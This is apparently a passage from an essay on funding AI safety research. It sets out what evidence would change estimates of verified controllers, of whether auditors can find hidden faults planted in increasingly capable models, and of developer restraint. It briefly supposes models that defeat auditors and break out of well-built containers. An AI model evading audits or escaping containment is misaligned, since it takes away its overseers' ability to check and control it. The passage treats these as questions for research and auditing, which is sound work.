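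The most convincing sign for d would be a verified controller in an open physical setting, where weather, equipment and people can behave in ways the designers didn't expect. Outsiders should set the specification and the model's assumptions before the trial, then count how often those assumptions fail, even when no accident follows.

One month without a failure would prove little. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the assumptions fail on fewer than one day in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 days without a failure. That is more than eight years at one site, or 100 days at each of 30 sites if the sites are independent, but 100 days would miss most of the year's weather. Funders can expect the first demonstrations to raise d gradually.

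ARIA's schedule provides an earlier test. If the tools due at the end of 2027 are a year late and delay the rest of the work, funders should lower d, even if AI has proved many theorems by then.

The most useful evidence about p would come from planting hidden faults in successive models and seeing whether auditors can still find them. If auditors' success fell sharply as models became more capable, prosaic methods would look less likely to suffice. Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will survive the step from human-level to superhuman AI. If auditors kept succeeding on models that surpassed them in most other ways, that would provide some of this evidence, and p should fall.

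If models that defeated the auditors also broke out of well-built containers, making AI safe would look out of reach rather than just hard. That would give funders a reason to support a slowdown, but not to hire more people to write proofs.

The clearest evidence about c would be what developers do when safety is expensive. A company that held back a profitable model for six months because an audit failed would show that developers can stick with costly methods despite competition. A signed promise to do so would be much weaker evidence, because it would not yet have cost the company any money.
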